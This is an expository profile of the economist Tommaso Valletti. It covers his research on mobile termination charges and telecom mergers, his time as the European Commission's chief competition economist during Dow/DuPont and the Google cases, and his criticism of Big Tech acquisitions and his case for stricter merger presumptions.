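# Tommaso Valletti: economist of telecoms and mergers, European Commission chief competition economist, critic of Big Tech

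## Education, academic career and research on mobile phone markets

Tommaso Valletti (born 1969) is an Italian economist and Professor of Economics at Imperial College Business School in London. He built his reputation on research into telephone networks. He was Chief Competition Economist of the European Commission from September 2016 to August 2019, and has since publicly criticised how authorities review mergers, especially those of the largest technology companies.

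Valletti trained first as an engineer. His Imperial College London staff profile, *Professor Tommaso Valletti*, lists a master's degree in engineering from the Politecnico di Torino, a flute diploma from Turin, and an MSc and a PhD in economics from the London School of Economics (LSE). He then taught at the LSE and in Turin. By 2009 he held posts at Imperial and the University of Rome Tor Vergata. He still gave the Rome affiliation in 2017, though Imperial now lists it as a past one. From 2010 to 2012 he also held a chair in the innovation and regulation of digital services at Telecom ParisTech and the Ecole Polytechnique in Paris.

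While teaching, Valletti sat on panels of academic advisers to Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, and to the UK Competition Commission. He was also academic director of the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, according to an earlier biography at the Barcelona School of Economics. From 2002 to 2005 he was a board director of Consip, Italy's public procurement agency.

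Valletti's most cited paper, written with Oriana Bandiera and Andrea Prat and published in 2009, is about procurement. They compared what Italian public bodies paid for the same standard goods and found that most of the waste came from inefficiency and a smaller part from corruption. Valletti, Gabriel Ahlfeldt and Pantelis Koutroumpis used British house prices to estimate what people will pay for fast broadband, and found that homes with better connections sold for more. He also found, with Alessandro Gavazza and Mattia Nardotto, that the spread of the internet lowered turnout in UK local elections.

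### The economics of merger review

Valletti's field is industrial organization, the branch of economics that studies how firms compete and what happens when few of them do. Much of the field's research concerns market power, a firm's ability to keep prices above, or quality below, what competition would allow. Because a merger can create market power immediately, most countries have merger control, a legal review in which an authority clears a merger, clears it with conditions or blocks it.

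The merger of the British mobile networks Vodafone and Three illustrates the steps of such a review. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers in the UK, first defined the markets by deciding which products compete with each other, so that it could measure market shares. The two markets in its *Full text decision* are retail mobile service, which the public buys, and wholesale service, which the networks sell to "virtual" operators, phone brands such as Tesco that have no masts of their own.

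The authority then sets out a theory of harm, its account of how the merger would damage competition. *Three/Vodafone*, a submission to the CMA by the telecoms research firm Assembly Research, summarises the retail theory. Under this theory, competition between Vodafone and Three had constrained both companies, and once they merged, the combined company and its rivals would probably have reason to raise prices or lower quality, for example by investing less.

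Most competition authorities use the consumer welfare standard, which judges mergers and conduct by their effect on consumers, in practice mostly through prices. This standard makes it hard for firms to justify a merger by promising savings. Genakos, Valletti and Verboven (2017), in *Evaluating Market Consolidation in Mobile Communications*, note that authorities want savings in marginal cost, the cost of serving one more customer, because those are the savings that lead to lower prices. Closing a duplicate head office, for example, raises the company's profits without lowering phone bills. Authorities also want proof that the firms could not have made the savings without merging.

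### The waterbed effect

When someone calls a mobile phone from a landline, the landline company pays the mobile network a fee, called a termination charge, for delivering the call. In Europe and most of the world, the caller bears the whole cost. The person receiving the call chose the mobile network but has little reason to care what callers pay. The landline company cannot use a cheaper network, since only one can connect calls to that number. So a mobile network can compete fiercely for subscribers and still have a monopoly over calls to them.

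In the VoxEU column *Mobile regulation and waterbed effect*, Genakos and Valletti cite an estimate that mobile operators in France, Germany and the UK collected €19 billion above cost between 1998 and 2002. The UK imposed price controls on its two largest operators from 1998. A 2002 European framework then required every member state to examine the market, and every regulator that completed its review found a problem and ordered cuts.

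Mobile networks spent at least some of this money on cheap deals to attract subscribers, because each new subscriber brought in termination income. Suppose a network loses £10 a year per customer when the regulator cuts its charge. If competition had already forced it to pass the whole £10 on to customers through lower bills, it has no profit from the charge to absorb the loss, and bills rise by £10. This is the full waterbed effect, so called because pushing one price down makes another rise. If the network had been keeping £6 as profit, bills rise by only £4, a partial effect. Landline callers gain either way, but mobile customers pay for more of that gain in the first case. Paul Geroski, a chairman of the Competition Commission, coined the name during the early UK investigations.

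How much of the loss reaches customers depends on the market. In the model that Genakos and Valletti (2009), in *Testing the "Waterbed" Effect in Mobile Telephony*, set out for equal-sized networks, the fraction is

(1 − s)² / [(1 − s)² + s × u]

where s is the share of the population that each network serves and u is the share with no mobile phone. If everyone has a phone and at least two networks compete, u is zero and the whole £10 goes onto bills. A single network serving 60% of the population would pass on exactly £4. Three equal networks serving the same 60% between them would pass on about £8.90. The effect should therefore be strongest where competition is intense and nearly everyone already subscribes.

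Genakos and Valletti tested this with quarterly data on operators in more than twenty countries over six years. Their price data covered the cheapest available bill for light, medium and heavy users at the two largest operators in each country. Because countries began regulating at different times, Genakos and Valletti could compare the change in bills where cuts had started with the general trend elsewhere. Comparing bills only before and after regulation would have shown little, because technology was pushing down mobile prices everywhere.

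Their main finding was that regulation cut termination charges by about 10% and raised mobile bills by about 5%, or roughly €25 a year per subscriber. Estimates of the increase in bills ranged from 2% to 15%. The estimate was 13.3% when they recorded only whether a country regulated, and 4.7% when they also measured how severe the cuts were. Profits fell too, which suggests a partial effect, but the profit data were noisier and several of those estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

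Genakos and Valletti checked whether regulators had stepped in where bills were already high, and found that bills in the countries where they did so had previously been lower than elsewhere. The study still has weaknesses, because its bills were hypothetical, assumed fixed patterns of use, left out handset subsidies, and covered only two operators per country. Genakos and Valletti also acknowledge research funding from Vodafone, one of the companies whose termination income the regulators were cutting.

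In *Evaluating a Decade of Mobile Termination Rate Regulation* (2014), Genakos and Valletti returned to the question with data from 27 countries for 2002 to 2011, and found that the effect visible until early 2006 had disappeared. They attributed this to the growth of calls between mobiles. As their earlier paper had explained, when two mobile networks charge each other high fees, each raises the other's costs, and on pay-as-you-go tariffs this helps both keep call prices up, so cutting the fees can lower bills. Over the full decade they found no evidence that regulation had reduced operators' profits or investment, which removed most of the case against further cuts.

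### What happens when four networks become three

By the mid-2010s the debate in European telecoms had moved from termination charges to mergers. Operators said they needed to merge because falling revenues left them unable to pay for new networks, while authorities worried about prices. Genakos and colleagues studied both investment and prices, using data on 33 OECD countries from 2002 to 2014. They wrote an earlier version of the study for CERRE.

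They measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. Four equal networks give an index of 0.25 and three give 0.33, a rise of 8 points if the index is scaled to 100. Comparing the index directly with prices is unreliable because each affects the other, since a network that cuts its prices also gains market share. Regulators had often let small new networks set higher termination charges than the established ones. This helped the newcomers grow but gave the two largest operators, whose bills the study tracked, no direct reason to change their prices. They used this difference in charges to isolate changes in concentration that prices had not caused.

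In their main estimate, a merger that reduces four equal networks to three raises bills by 16.3% compared with no merger, with a 90% confidence interval from 7.9% to 24.7%. Bills might still fall after a merger, because mobile prices were already dropping by about 2.2% a quarter. Investment per operator rises by 19.3%.

Few mergers join networks of equal size, so Valletti and his co-authors also predicted the effects of three mergers that had taken place, using estimates from European countries only.

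| Merger | Rise in concentration (points) | Predicted change in bills | Predicted change in investment per operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical: four equal networks to three | 8.0 | +16.3% | +19.3% |
| Orange and Hutchison, Austria (4 to 3) | 6.4 | +6.6% | +13.3% |
| T-Mobile and Orange, UK (5 to 4) | 6.9 | +6.9% | +13.9% |
| T-Mobile and Orange, Netherlands (4 to 3) | 3.6 | +3.7% | +7.5% |

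These figures are much less alarming than 16%. But Aguzzoni and colleagues (2015), who studied the Dutch merger for the European Commission, estimated a price rise of 10% to 17%, well above the model's 3.7%. The effects clearly vary a lot around the average.

If a merger reduces four operators to three and each then invests 19% more, together they still invest about 10% less than the four did. Total investment by country, however, showed no statistically significant change in either direction. This is mildly encouraging for the operators, since theory predicts a fall in total investment unless the merger brings some efficiency. But that efficiency could consist entirely of savings in fixed costs, which would not benefit customers. The data could not show what the operators spent the money on.

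Bruno Liebhaberg, CERRE's director general, complained in CERRE's *Evaluating market consolidation in mobile communications* that European merger policy had put low prices ahead of investment, and praised the study for bringing out the trade-off between the two. Valletti came to emphasise the price rise, arguing that it was measurable while the benefit to consumers was not.

### Vodafone and Three

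He made that case at length when Vodafone and CK Hutchison, the owner of Three, agreed in June 2023 to merge the third- and fourth-largest UK networks. Valletti (2023) predicted that the merger would raise mobile prices by 15% to 50%, adding £50 to £180 to the average annual bill. He prepared the report, *Why the proposed Vodafone – Three merger will harm Britain*, with the Balanced Economy Project, a campaign group.

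The bottom of that range is the 16.3% estimate, rounded down. The rest comes from the research firm Rewheel, which compared prices in countries with more and less concentrated markets. Such comparisons are weaker evidence because the countries differ in many other ways. Even 15% looks high for this merger. In Valletti's report, the rise in UK concentration is about 5.3 points, not 8. For a rise of that size, the main estimate in the 2017 study implies a price increase of about 11%, and the European estimate implies one between 5% and 6%. Across some 65 million users, that would still add up to a significant sum.

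In October 2023 Valletti gave evidence to MPs, where he faced the operators' best arguments (Business and Trade Committee, *Three-Vodafone merger*, 2023). Jorge Padilla of the consultancy Compass Lexecon argued that scale supports investment in two ways: a larger company spreads fixed costs over more customers, and combining two sets of masts and radio spectrum yields more capacity per pound spent. He put Three's return on capital at 1%, against a cost of capital of 8%, and asked why anyone would keep investing on those terms. Karen Egan of the research firm Enders Analysis added that two weak networks put little pressure on the two strong ones, and that a merged third network would put more pressure on them.

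Valletti replied that he had heard the same plea at every change of technology for 25 years. He said the UK was big enough to exhaust economies of scale, and that France and Italy, which are of similar size, each supported four networks. If Three really was failing, the law already provided a failing firm defence, with a high standard of proof.

The two sides partly used different measures of price. Padilla pointed out that the price per gigabyte had fallen after mergers in Austria, Ireland and Germany. But people use more data every year, so the price per gigabyte can fall while the monthly bill goes up. The Balanced Economy Project makes this objection in *Block the Vodafone - Three merger*, and also notes that Vodafone and Three had commissioned Compass Lexecon's review of the evidence. Valletti argued that falling prices prove little, because the fall should be compared with how far prices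 would have fallen without a merger. Padilla's better argument was that Valletti's data were old and described an average merger, while Vodafone and Three were both lagging behind their competitors.

Valletti and Egan agreed that mergers leave a country's total investment about the same, but Egan inferred that money no longer spent on duplicate networks must go into better coverage. Valletti called this "an illogical step", because he had tracked operators' capital spending but could not tell what it had bought. He concluded that consumers would bear a definite cost in return for an unenforceable promise. He later appeared at a CMA hearing with Unite, a trade union opposed to the merger. In *Unite's polling submission*, he described the union's poll of customers as an addition to a "long list of compelling evidence" against the deal.

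At first the CMA seemed to agree. In September 2024 it provisionally found that tens of millions of customers would face higher prices or a reduced service, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *British watchdog sets out mobile-deal concerns* (2024). Three months later it cleared the merger with conditions. According to Clifford Chance's *CMA clears Vodafone UK merger* (2024), the CMA reasoned that better networks would in time make the three remaining operators compete hard enough to stop the merger from raising prices, but that customers needed protection until then.

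The conditions directly address Valletti's complaint about unenforceable promises. According to the CMA's *How we are investigating the Vodafone/Three potential merger*, the companies must carry out an eight-year network plan and report on it every year, supervised by Ofcom and the CMA. For three years, they must also cap selected tariffs and offer virtual operators preset wholesale terms. Compass Lexecon (2026) says the decision may mark a shift in how authorities judge mobile mergers, with the analysis centred on efficiencies and less weight given to the number of competitors. Valletti had wanted the deal stopped, but the companies completed it in 2025. The price caps will expire before the network plan is half finished. For the rest of the plan, holding down bills will depend on competition among three networks.

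## Chief economist at the European Commission: the Dow/DuPont merger

Before he argued against Vodafone and Three as an outsider, Valletti was chief economist at DG COMP, the European Commission's Directorate-General for Competition, from 2016 to 2019. DG COMP enforces EU merger and antitrust law. The Commission created the post in 2003, after EU judges had overturned three of its merger decisions in one year, partly because of weak economics.

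In an interview for *The European System of Monopoly* in The Counterbalance, a newsletter of the Balanced Economy Project, Valletti said his team had 30 people. The team's economists work alongside the officials who run each case and check the studies that companies submit. The commissioners make the decisions, with advice from the chief economist. Valletti says he "contributed to" blocking the three mergers in the table, which also lists the main fines of the period.

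| Commission decision | Concern | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Börse/London Stock Exchange, blocked 2017 | Near-monopoly in clearing bond trades | The companies dropped the deal |
| Siemens/Alstom, blocked 2019 | Rail signalling and very fast trains | The companies dropped the deal |
| Tata Steel/Thyssenkrupp, blocked 2019 | Steel for cars and packaging | EU courts upheld the decision in 2022 and 2024 |
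| Google Shopping, €2.4 billion fine, 2017 | Search results that favoured Google's own shopping service | EU courts upheld the fine in 2021 and 2024 |
| Google Android, €4.3 billion fine, 2018 | Terms that made phone makers pre-install Google's apps | The General Court upheld most of the decision in 2022 and cut the fine to €4.1 billion; Google appealed |
| Google AdSense, €1.5 billion fine, 2019 | Contracts that kept rivals' search adverts off websites | The General Court annulled the fine in 2024 |
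| Qualcomm, €997 million fine, 2018 | Payments to Apple for using only Qualcomm's chips | The General Court annulled the fine in 2022 |
| Qualcomm, €242 million fine, 2019 | Chips sold below cost to drive out a rival | The General Court upheld nearly all of the fine in 2024 |

It is hard to say how much Valletti contributed to this record. The Commission had opened the Shopping case in 2010, six years before he arrived. He recalled questioning academics who had built a model for Qualcomm, while a lawyer told them not to answer. He thought that officials were too afraid of losing in court, and that an authority that never lost a case was not ambitious enough.

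### Dow/DuPont

The case most closely tied to Valletti's own research began in December 2015, when the American chemical companies Dow and DuPont agreed to merge. Together they were worth about $130 billion. Both sold pesticides, which include weedkillers and fungicides as well as insecticides. The Commission found that the merger would raise prices for some existing pesticides, a routine concern in merger reviews, and that the merged company would develop fewer new ones.

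A new active ingredient for pesticides takes about ten years to reach farmers. Only five companies worldwide carried out the whole process from discovery to sale: BASF, Bayer, Syngenta, Dow and DuPont. Valletti said in ProMarket's *Mergers Are Bad for Innovation* (2017) that there had been about 40 pesticide firms in the 1960s.

The Commission had examined research in earlier mergers, including several between makers of drugs and medical devices. There it usually looked for two similar products in development and asked whether the merged company would drop one. In Dow/DuPont it went beyond specific products in development and looked at innovation more generally (Todino, van de Walle and Stoican, 2019, *EU Merger Control and Harm to Innovation*). Its argument, known as the innovation theory of harm, was that a merger of rival innovators reduces their incentive to develop new products.

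Market shares cannot measure competition to develop pesticides that do not yet exist, so the Commission compared the companies' patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. It found that Dow and DuPont were stronger innovators than their sales suggested. It also identified areas where both were looking for similar weedkillers, insecticides or fungicides. Internal documents indicated that the merged company would cut research spending. These documents are probably the most persuasive evidence, because they show what the companies planned to do.

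In March 2017 the Commission cleared the merger on the condition that DuPont sell much of its pesticide business and nearly all of its global pesticide research organization (the laboratories, staff and products in development). The American company FMC bought most of what DuPont sold. Selling only a few existing products would have dealt with the price problem, but would not have replaced DuPont as a company able to discover new pesticides.

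Valletti told ProMarket that critics had accused the Commission of "crystal ball gazing" and called the remedy unprecedented. *Significant Impediment to Industry Innovation*, a white paper by the International Center for Law & Economics, a US think tank, called the theory a departure from established EU practice. *Horizontal mergers and innovation* (2018), on the competition law blog Chilling Competition, saw little new in it. EU guidelines on cooperation between competitors already allowed officials to judge rivalry by research capabilities where no product yet existed.

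The Commission applied the theory again in 2018, when Bayer bought the seed company Monsanto. Bayer had to sell most of its field-crop seed business and the research organization behind it, and BASF bought both. Valletti said in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on Structural Presumption for Merger Review* (2023) that in both cases the innovation analysis had led the Commission to demand a much larger divestiture than it otherwise would have.

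### Why a merger might reduce innovation

Three months after the Dow/DuPont decision, Valletti and two Commission economists published the theory in its most basic form in *A Simple Model of Mergers and Innovation* (Federico, Langus and Valletti, 2017). In the model, n firms, each with one laboratory, try to discover the same product. Each firm chooses how much effort to make, which determines its probability of success, w. Each increase in that probability costs more than the one before.

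A firm earns a prize of 1 if it alone succeeds and nothing if it fails. If exactly two rival firms succeed, price competition reduces the prize to δ each, where δ is at most one half. If three or more succeed, competition eliminates the profit.

Suppose two of the firms merge and keep both laboratories. If one laboratory fails, a success in the other is worth as much as it was before the merger. The difference arises when one laboratory has succeeded and every outside firm has failed. An independent second laboratory could still earn δ by succeeding too, partly by taking customers from the first. The merged firm would gain nothing from the second success, because it already has the whole prize and the two products are identical. So the merger reduces the expected reward for extra effort by

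δ × w × (1 − w)ⁿ⁻²

This is the lost prize, multiplied by the chance that the partner succeeds and by the chance that all n − 2 outsiders fail. The merged firm therefore puts less effort into both laboratories.

The firms outside the merger respond by increasing their research effort. Federico and colleagues proved that, for small values of δ, total effort still falls if the industry has few enough firms. In their worked example the cut-off is 30 firms, and the pesticide industry had five. They also proved that consumers lose when δ is small, and found the same at higher values in simulations with five and ten firms. Part of that loss would occur even if research effort did not change, because when both merged laboratories succeed, their products no longer compete on price.

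The assumption that a second success is worthless to the merged firm matters a great deal, as an invented example with two firms shows. Each laboratory can achieve a probability of success x by spending 100x². If only one laboratory succeeds, its owner earns 100. If both succeed, rivals earn 40 each, while a merged firm earns a joint profit that depends on how different the two products are.

| Who owns the laboratories | Joint profit if both succeed | Chance of success per laboratory | Chance that at least one succeeds |
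|---|---|---|---|
| Two rivals | 80 | 38.5% | 62.1% |
| Merged firm, identical products | 100 | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| Merged firm, somewhat different products | 120 | 35.7% | 58.7% |
| Merged firm, more valuable combination | 150 | 40.0% | 64.0% |

If joint profit is 120, the second success adds only 20 for the merged firm, less than the 40 a rival would earn, so the merged firm does less research. If joint profit is 150, the second success adds 50, and the merged firm does more. The break-even point is 140. In *Mergers and Investments*, a review of the research, Lefouili and Madio (2025) report the general rule that, without shared knowledge or other efficiencies, a merger of the only two firms in a market increases innovation only if a second success adds more to the merged firm's profit than a rival would have earned from it.

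### The critics and the replies

Marc Bourreau, Bruno Jullien and Yassine Lefouili built a more general model of how a merger changes the profit from innovation. A merged firm can charge more, so it earns more from each customer that a better product attracts, which encourages innovation. But some of those customers would come from the merger partner, and the merged firm no longer gains much by winning them.

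Which force is stronger depends partly on whether a better product or a lower price takes more customers from the merger partner. Suppose a merger creates enough savings that prices would not change if innovation stayed the same. In the model, such a merger reduces innovation if the better product takes more, and increases it if the lower price does. An authority could try to measure both effects, though this would be difficult for products that do not exist yet.

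Bourreau and Jullien also studied a case close to Valletti's work on telephone networks. When two operators merge into a monopoly, higher margins can make it worthwhile to bring a new technology to more places. But prices rise and fewer places have a choice of products, so consumers may gain or lose overall.

Federico, Langus and Valletti took up the point about margins with a fuller model in *Horizontal Mergers and Product Innovation* (2018). They found that higher prices encouraged innovation, but that the loss of rivalry outweighed this in every simulation. The merged firm innovated less and consumers were worse off. This is a reasonable answer, but simulations cover only the kinds of demand that the modellers choose. In *Mergers and R&D Investment* (2026), Moraga-González and Motchenkova found standard models in which the merged firm innovates more, for example when customers care little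 about price.

Another objection concerns spillovers, the benefits that one firm's research brings to others. If Dow's discoveries help DuPont develop something similar, Dow bears the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit. A merged company would receive the benefits to both firms, so it might do more research. Federico and colleagues accept this, and their 2018 result applies only without spillovers or cost savings. Strong patents make imitation harder, which weakens the objection in an industry like pesticides. But patents may strengthen the case for a merger if the combined company can use discoveries that each firm would otherwise keep to itself.

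Vincenzo Denicolò and Michele Polo challenged the 2017 model's assumption that the merged firm divides its effort equally between its laboratories. If both laboratories discover the same thing, the money spent on one is wasted, so the firm might do better to close one and put more into the other. Their 2018 paper, *Duplicative research, mergers and innovation*, showed that this can reverse the model's result.

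If research in the invented example cost only 40x², and two successes always shared a total profit of 100, rivals would each choose a 77% chance of success. They would spend about 47 in total, and at least one would succeed 95% of the time. A merged firm would close one laboratory and spend just 40 on the other, which would be certain to succeed. If research still cost 100x², however, the merged firm would keep both laboratories and cut each one's chance of success from 40% to 33%.

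The objection is therefore strongest when success is likely. For the research costs that Denicolò and Polo consider realistic, equal effort remains the best choice until each laboratory's chance of success reaches somewhere between a third and a half. The chance may well be lower in early pesticide research, since most candidate chemicals fail, but neither paper estimates it for a whole laboratory.

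Valletti dismissed such work, telling The Counterbalance that companies had paid academics to find "second order effects" that would undermine the Commission's results. Denicolò and Polo disclose that their paper grew out of a project sponsored by Compass Lexecon and the law firm Baker McKenzie. Their algebra is still correct, and later surveys treat it as a real limit on the 2017 result.

He returned to the debate in August 2025 with a short paper in *Economics Letters*, "The innovation theory of harm in merger control: Some clarifications". It discusses, among other things, a model by Arijit Mukherjee in which a merger can increase research into cheaper production. Mukherjee had assumed that after a merger, a discovery in one laboratory would cut costs for both businesses. According to Lefouili and Madio, Valletti observed that without this benefit the merger could not increase research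 in that model. Moraga-González and Motchenkova reached the same conclusion. The apparent counterexample therefore depended on an efficiency that the companies would have to prove in a real case.

Together, these papers do not support a rule that mergers always reduce innovation, but they give more support to Valletti's concern about harm to consumers. In the single-product examples that Moraga-González and Motchenkova examined, consumers rarely gained from a merger without efficiencies, even when research increased, because higher prices cancelled out the benefit. *Mergers, Innovation Efficiencies, and the Investment Channel*, by Pietola, Tarantino and Zenger, models suppliers competing for a contract and finds that a merger without efficiencies leaves innovation unchanged but still harms the buyer.

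### Did the theory last?

By 2023 Valletti had concluded that the innovation analysis had failed, and he told The Capitol Forum that it had made no impact. Consultants had disputed every measure, from patent counts to citations, and officials who had "scars" from those fights had gone back to analysing prices. He had once believed that broadening the consumer welfare standard to include innovation would improve merger control. He now thought that it gave companies more to argue about, and that authorities needed simpler rules.

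But Imperial College London, his employer, had claimed that his work influenced policy between 2016 and 2020. It made the claim in *The Impact of Applying an Innovation Theory of Harm in Merger Policy*, a submission to the UK's national research assessment. Universities have a reason to make such claims, since funding depends on them. However, Luca (2025), in *Global merger control innovation*, also describes innovation as increasingly central to merger control in many countries. Gürkaynak and Teece (2025), in *Integrating innovation concepts into the merger control context*, complain that authorities often accept speculative claims of harm to innovation while rejecting companies' claims of benefits.

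Later Commission cases also suggest that Valletti overstated the failure. In 2022 the Commission blocked Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, from buying Grail, the developer of a blood test for cancer. It feared that Illumina would hold back rival companies that relied on its machines to develop similar tests. The decision centred on innovation, although the Commission withdrew it in 2024 after the EU's highest court ruled that it had lacked the power to review the deal. In 2023 the Commission objected to Adobe's planned purchase of the design software company Figma, partly because Figma might have grown into a stronger competitor. The companies abandoned the deal.

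But both cases involved specific products and identifiable competitors. Neither relied on the broader argument from Dow/DuPont, that a merger would reduce an industry's research into products nobody had yet discovered. Valletti's verdict is more convincing if it refers only to that argument.

The political debate has moved towards the possible benefits of mergers. In a 2024 report for the Commission, Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister and European Central Bank president, recommended an "innovation defence" for companies that need to pool resources to compete globally. Some supporters of looser merger control go further and claim that it would raise investment in general. Neither the models nor Valletti's own study of mobile mergers gives much support for this broader claim. Draghi's proposal is narrower, and ProMarket notes that it would require companies to make commitments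 the Commission could check.

The Commission's draft of new merger guidelines lists the loss of innovation competition as a theory of harm, which suggests that the Commission still accepts the idea behind Dow/DuPont despite the dispute over it. The draft also introduces a "theory of benefit". According to ICLE, which welcomed the change, the Commission would have to judge benefits by the same standard of likelihood as the harms they offset. Under such a rule, Dow and DuPont could have answered the Commission's forecast of less research with a forecast of better research.

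## Facebook, Google and the case for a presumption against mergers by very large firms

Valletti returned to Imperial College London in 2019 and headed its Department of Economics and Public Policy until 2023. He served on the boards of two UK financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (2019 to 2022) and the Payment Systems Regulator (from April 2020). Imperial still lists the second post, but he left it in November 2025, according to the regulator's *Annual report and accounts 2025/26* (2026). He directs the competition policy network of the Centre for Economic Policy Research, a European network of economists, and has been an adjunct professor at the Norwegian School of Economics since January 2023.

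Valletti's work in Brussels led him to research Facebook and Google. In a profile from that time, Imperial College London's *Tommaso Valletti*, he described them as companies designed to learn about individuals and compete for their attention. He and Andrea Prat modelled this idea in "Attention Oligopoly" (2022). Suppose a new shoe company wants to advertise to someone who uses two apps. If the apps have different owners, an established shoe company must outbid the newcomer on both to keep it away. If one company owns both, it can profit by selling less advertising space at a higher price. The newcomer may then be shut out, which raises the price of shoes even though the apps remain free. The harm depends on how many people use both apps, even if the apps do quite different things.

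### Instagram and WhatsApp

Facebook agreed to buy the photo-sharing app Instagram in April 2012 for $1 billion in cash and shares. Facebook's share price then fell, so the deal was worth about $715 million when it closed. The UK's Office of Fair Trading, a predecessor of the CMA, compared Instagram mainly with other apps for taking and editing photos, such as Camera+ and Hipstamatic, and found plenty of competitors. Valletti complained to The Counterbalance that officials and consultants had debated for hours and ended up with a market for "Online Camera Apps!" The authority also saw little threat to competition in advertising, because Instagram had no advertising revenue, and it cleared the deal.

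Emails that a US congressional committee published in 2020 suggest that Facebook saw Instagram as more than a camera app. Facebook's finance chief asked Mark Zuckerberg whether the purpose of buying Instagram was to neutralise a competitor, hire talented staff or improve Facebook's own product. Zuckerberg said it was partly to neutralise a competitor and partly to improve the product. Within an hour he wrote again to deny that he wanted to stop Instagram from competing.

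In February 2014 Facebook agreed to buy the messaging service WhatsApp for $19 billion. Facebook's shares then rose, taking the price to nearly $22 billion by completion, so Valletti's figure of $21 billion is about right. WhatsApp had some 450 million users, but its 2013 revenue was only $10 million, too little to require an EU review. Tzanaki, in *Dynamism and Politics in EU Merger Control*, calls the EU's turnover thresholds "an almost impermeable barrier" to reviewing mergers in advance. The Commission examined the deal only because three member states could have reviewed it themselves and Facebook asked for a single EU review instead. It cleared the deal without conditions, finding that WhatsApp and Facebook's Messenger were not close competitors, that many people used several messaging apps, and that advertisers had plenty of alternatives to Facebook.

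Valletti believes the evidence to stop Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp existed at the time. He told The Capitol Forum that Facebook had bought Onavo, an Israeli company whose app recorded which other apps people used, and learned from it that WhatsApp was doing much better than Messenger. He said Zuckerberg then decided that it was better to buy than to make.

The documents support most of this story but not its order of events. Charts that a UK parliamentary committee published in 2018 show that Facebook already had Onavo's data in April 2013, six months before it bought the company. They also show that WhatsApp carried more than twice as many messages a day as Facebook's mobile service. But Zuckerberg wrote that "it is better to buy than compete" in a 2008 email, before WhatsApp existed. Valletti also called Onavo's data collection "probably illegal". In 2023 an Australian court ordered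 two Meta subsidiaries to pay A$20 million for misleading Onavo's users about what would happen to their data.

Facebook had also misled the Commission in 2014, when it said it could not reliably match WhatsApp accounts with Facebook accounts. Two years later WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers to their Facebook profiles. The Commission found that Facebook staff had known in 2014 that this was possible, and in May 2017, while Valletti was chief economist, it fined Facebook €110 million. It left the clearance in place because in 2014 it had also considered what would happen if Facebook did combine the data, and had still found no serious harm.

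### Can an authority undo a merger?

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had let Facebook, now Meta, buy Instagram and WhatsApp, but in December 2020 it sued to make the company sell both. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025, and the FTC appealed in January 2026.

The FTC had to prove that Meta was a monopoly at the time of the trial, not in 2012 or 2014. It defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family, which excluded TikTok and YouTube. Boasberg found that people now spent only 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% of their time on Instagram, looking at friends' posts. They spent most of the rest on videos and other posts like those on TikTok, so TikTok belonged in the market. The case therefore failed on market definition, the stage Valletti complains about most. But TikTok's growth suggests that buying Instagram and WhatsApp protected Facebook less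 than he implies.

If the FTC had won, Meta would probably have argued that it could no longer separate the businesses. Lawyers often say that a completed merger, like scrambled eggs, cannot be undone. Valletti and the American economist John Kwoka disputed this in *Scrambled Eggs and Paralyzed Policy* (2020). The United States broke up Standard Oil in 1911 and AT&T in 1984, governments have separated electricity grids from power stations, and companies often choose to sell or spin off divisions. Meta itself connected messaging on Instagram and Facebook in 2020 and disconnected it in 2023.

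Undoing a merger can still be expensive. In 2022 the CMA ordered Meta to sell Giphy, a library of animated images that Meta had bought two years earlier for at least $315 million. Meta sold it for $53 million. Losses like this are a good reason to decide whether to allow a merger before it happens, if authorities can do so reliably.

### Google and Fitbit

Google announced in November 2019 that it would buy Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers, for $2.1 billion. Google made software for smartwatches but no watch or tracker of its own, so a comparison of market shares would have shown little overlap. Valletti objected to the deal on two grounds.

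In September 2020 Valletti and 16 other economists published a warning titled "Google/Fitbit will monetise health data and harm consumers". Google could combine Fitbit's records of people's sleep and heart rate with what it already knew from their searches and phones. The economists feared that it would use this data to enter markets such as health insurance, where a company that can predict who will fall ill can pick profitable customers and charge others more. They doubted that anyone could properly monitor promises about data.

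The other concerned what Google would have done without Fitbit. In a killer acquisition, a company buys a product to shut it down. Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma estimated that between 5% and 7% of the drug company acquisitions they studied were of this kind. In the 2020 column "How tech rolls", Cristina Caffarra, Gregory Crawford and Valletti argued that technology companies often make "reverse killer acquisitions" instead, in which they keep the product they buy and give up their own effort to build a competing one. Consumers end up with one product instead of two, but the loss is easy to miss because no existing product is shut down.

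It is also hard to prove, because the buyer may never have started the project. The later evidence on Fitbit is ambiguous. Google released its own watch in 2022, which shows that it could make one, but the watch relies on Fitbit's health tracking.

The Commission cleared the deal in December 2020 after Google made a set of ten-year commitments. Google would not use European users' Fitbit health data for advertising and would store it separately from its advertising data. It would also let rival watches work with Android phones and, with users' consent, let other companies' services keep their access to Fitbit data. These commitments dealt with advertising but largely failed to address the fear about insurance, and they could not make up for the loss of a tracker that Google might have built itself. Valletti told The Counterbalance that he would have asked why "the most almighty firm in the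 world" needed to buy Fitbit at all.

### The proposal

In *Towards an effective merger review policy* (2024), Valletti and Filippo Lancieri, a law professor at Georgetown University, argue for a strong structural presumption, a rule that treats a merger as harmful because of the size of the firms or the concentration of the market, unless the firms prove otherwise. Valletti's slogan for it is "make, don't buy".

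The economic argument starts with two firms that sell the same product. In the standard model that Lancieri and Valletti use, a merger between them lowers the price only if the merged firm's marginal cost falls below that of the more efficient partner by more than

s₂ / (ε − s₁)

where s₁ is the market share of the more efficient partner, s₂ is the other partner's share, and ε is the percentage by which total sales fall when the price rises by 1%. If ε is 1, two firms with 10% of the market each need a saving of 11%. Firms with 30% and 20% need 29%, and firms with 50% and 40% need 80%. Savings that large are rare, so it makes sense to be suspicious when large rivals merge.

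Lancieri and Valletti would go further and apply the presumption to almost everything a very large company buys, including suppliers and businesses in unrelated markets. Valletti thinks it should apply to deals like Amazon's purchase of the supermarket chain Whole Foods. The formula does not support this, because it applies only to rivals. They defend the wider rule mainly on practical grounds. Boundaries between technology markets keep moving, and an authority that first had to prove that two companies were rivals would be back to arguing about market definition. They would accept weaker evidence of benefits where the companies do not compete.

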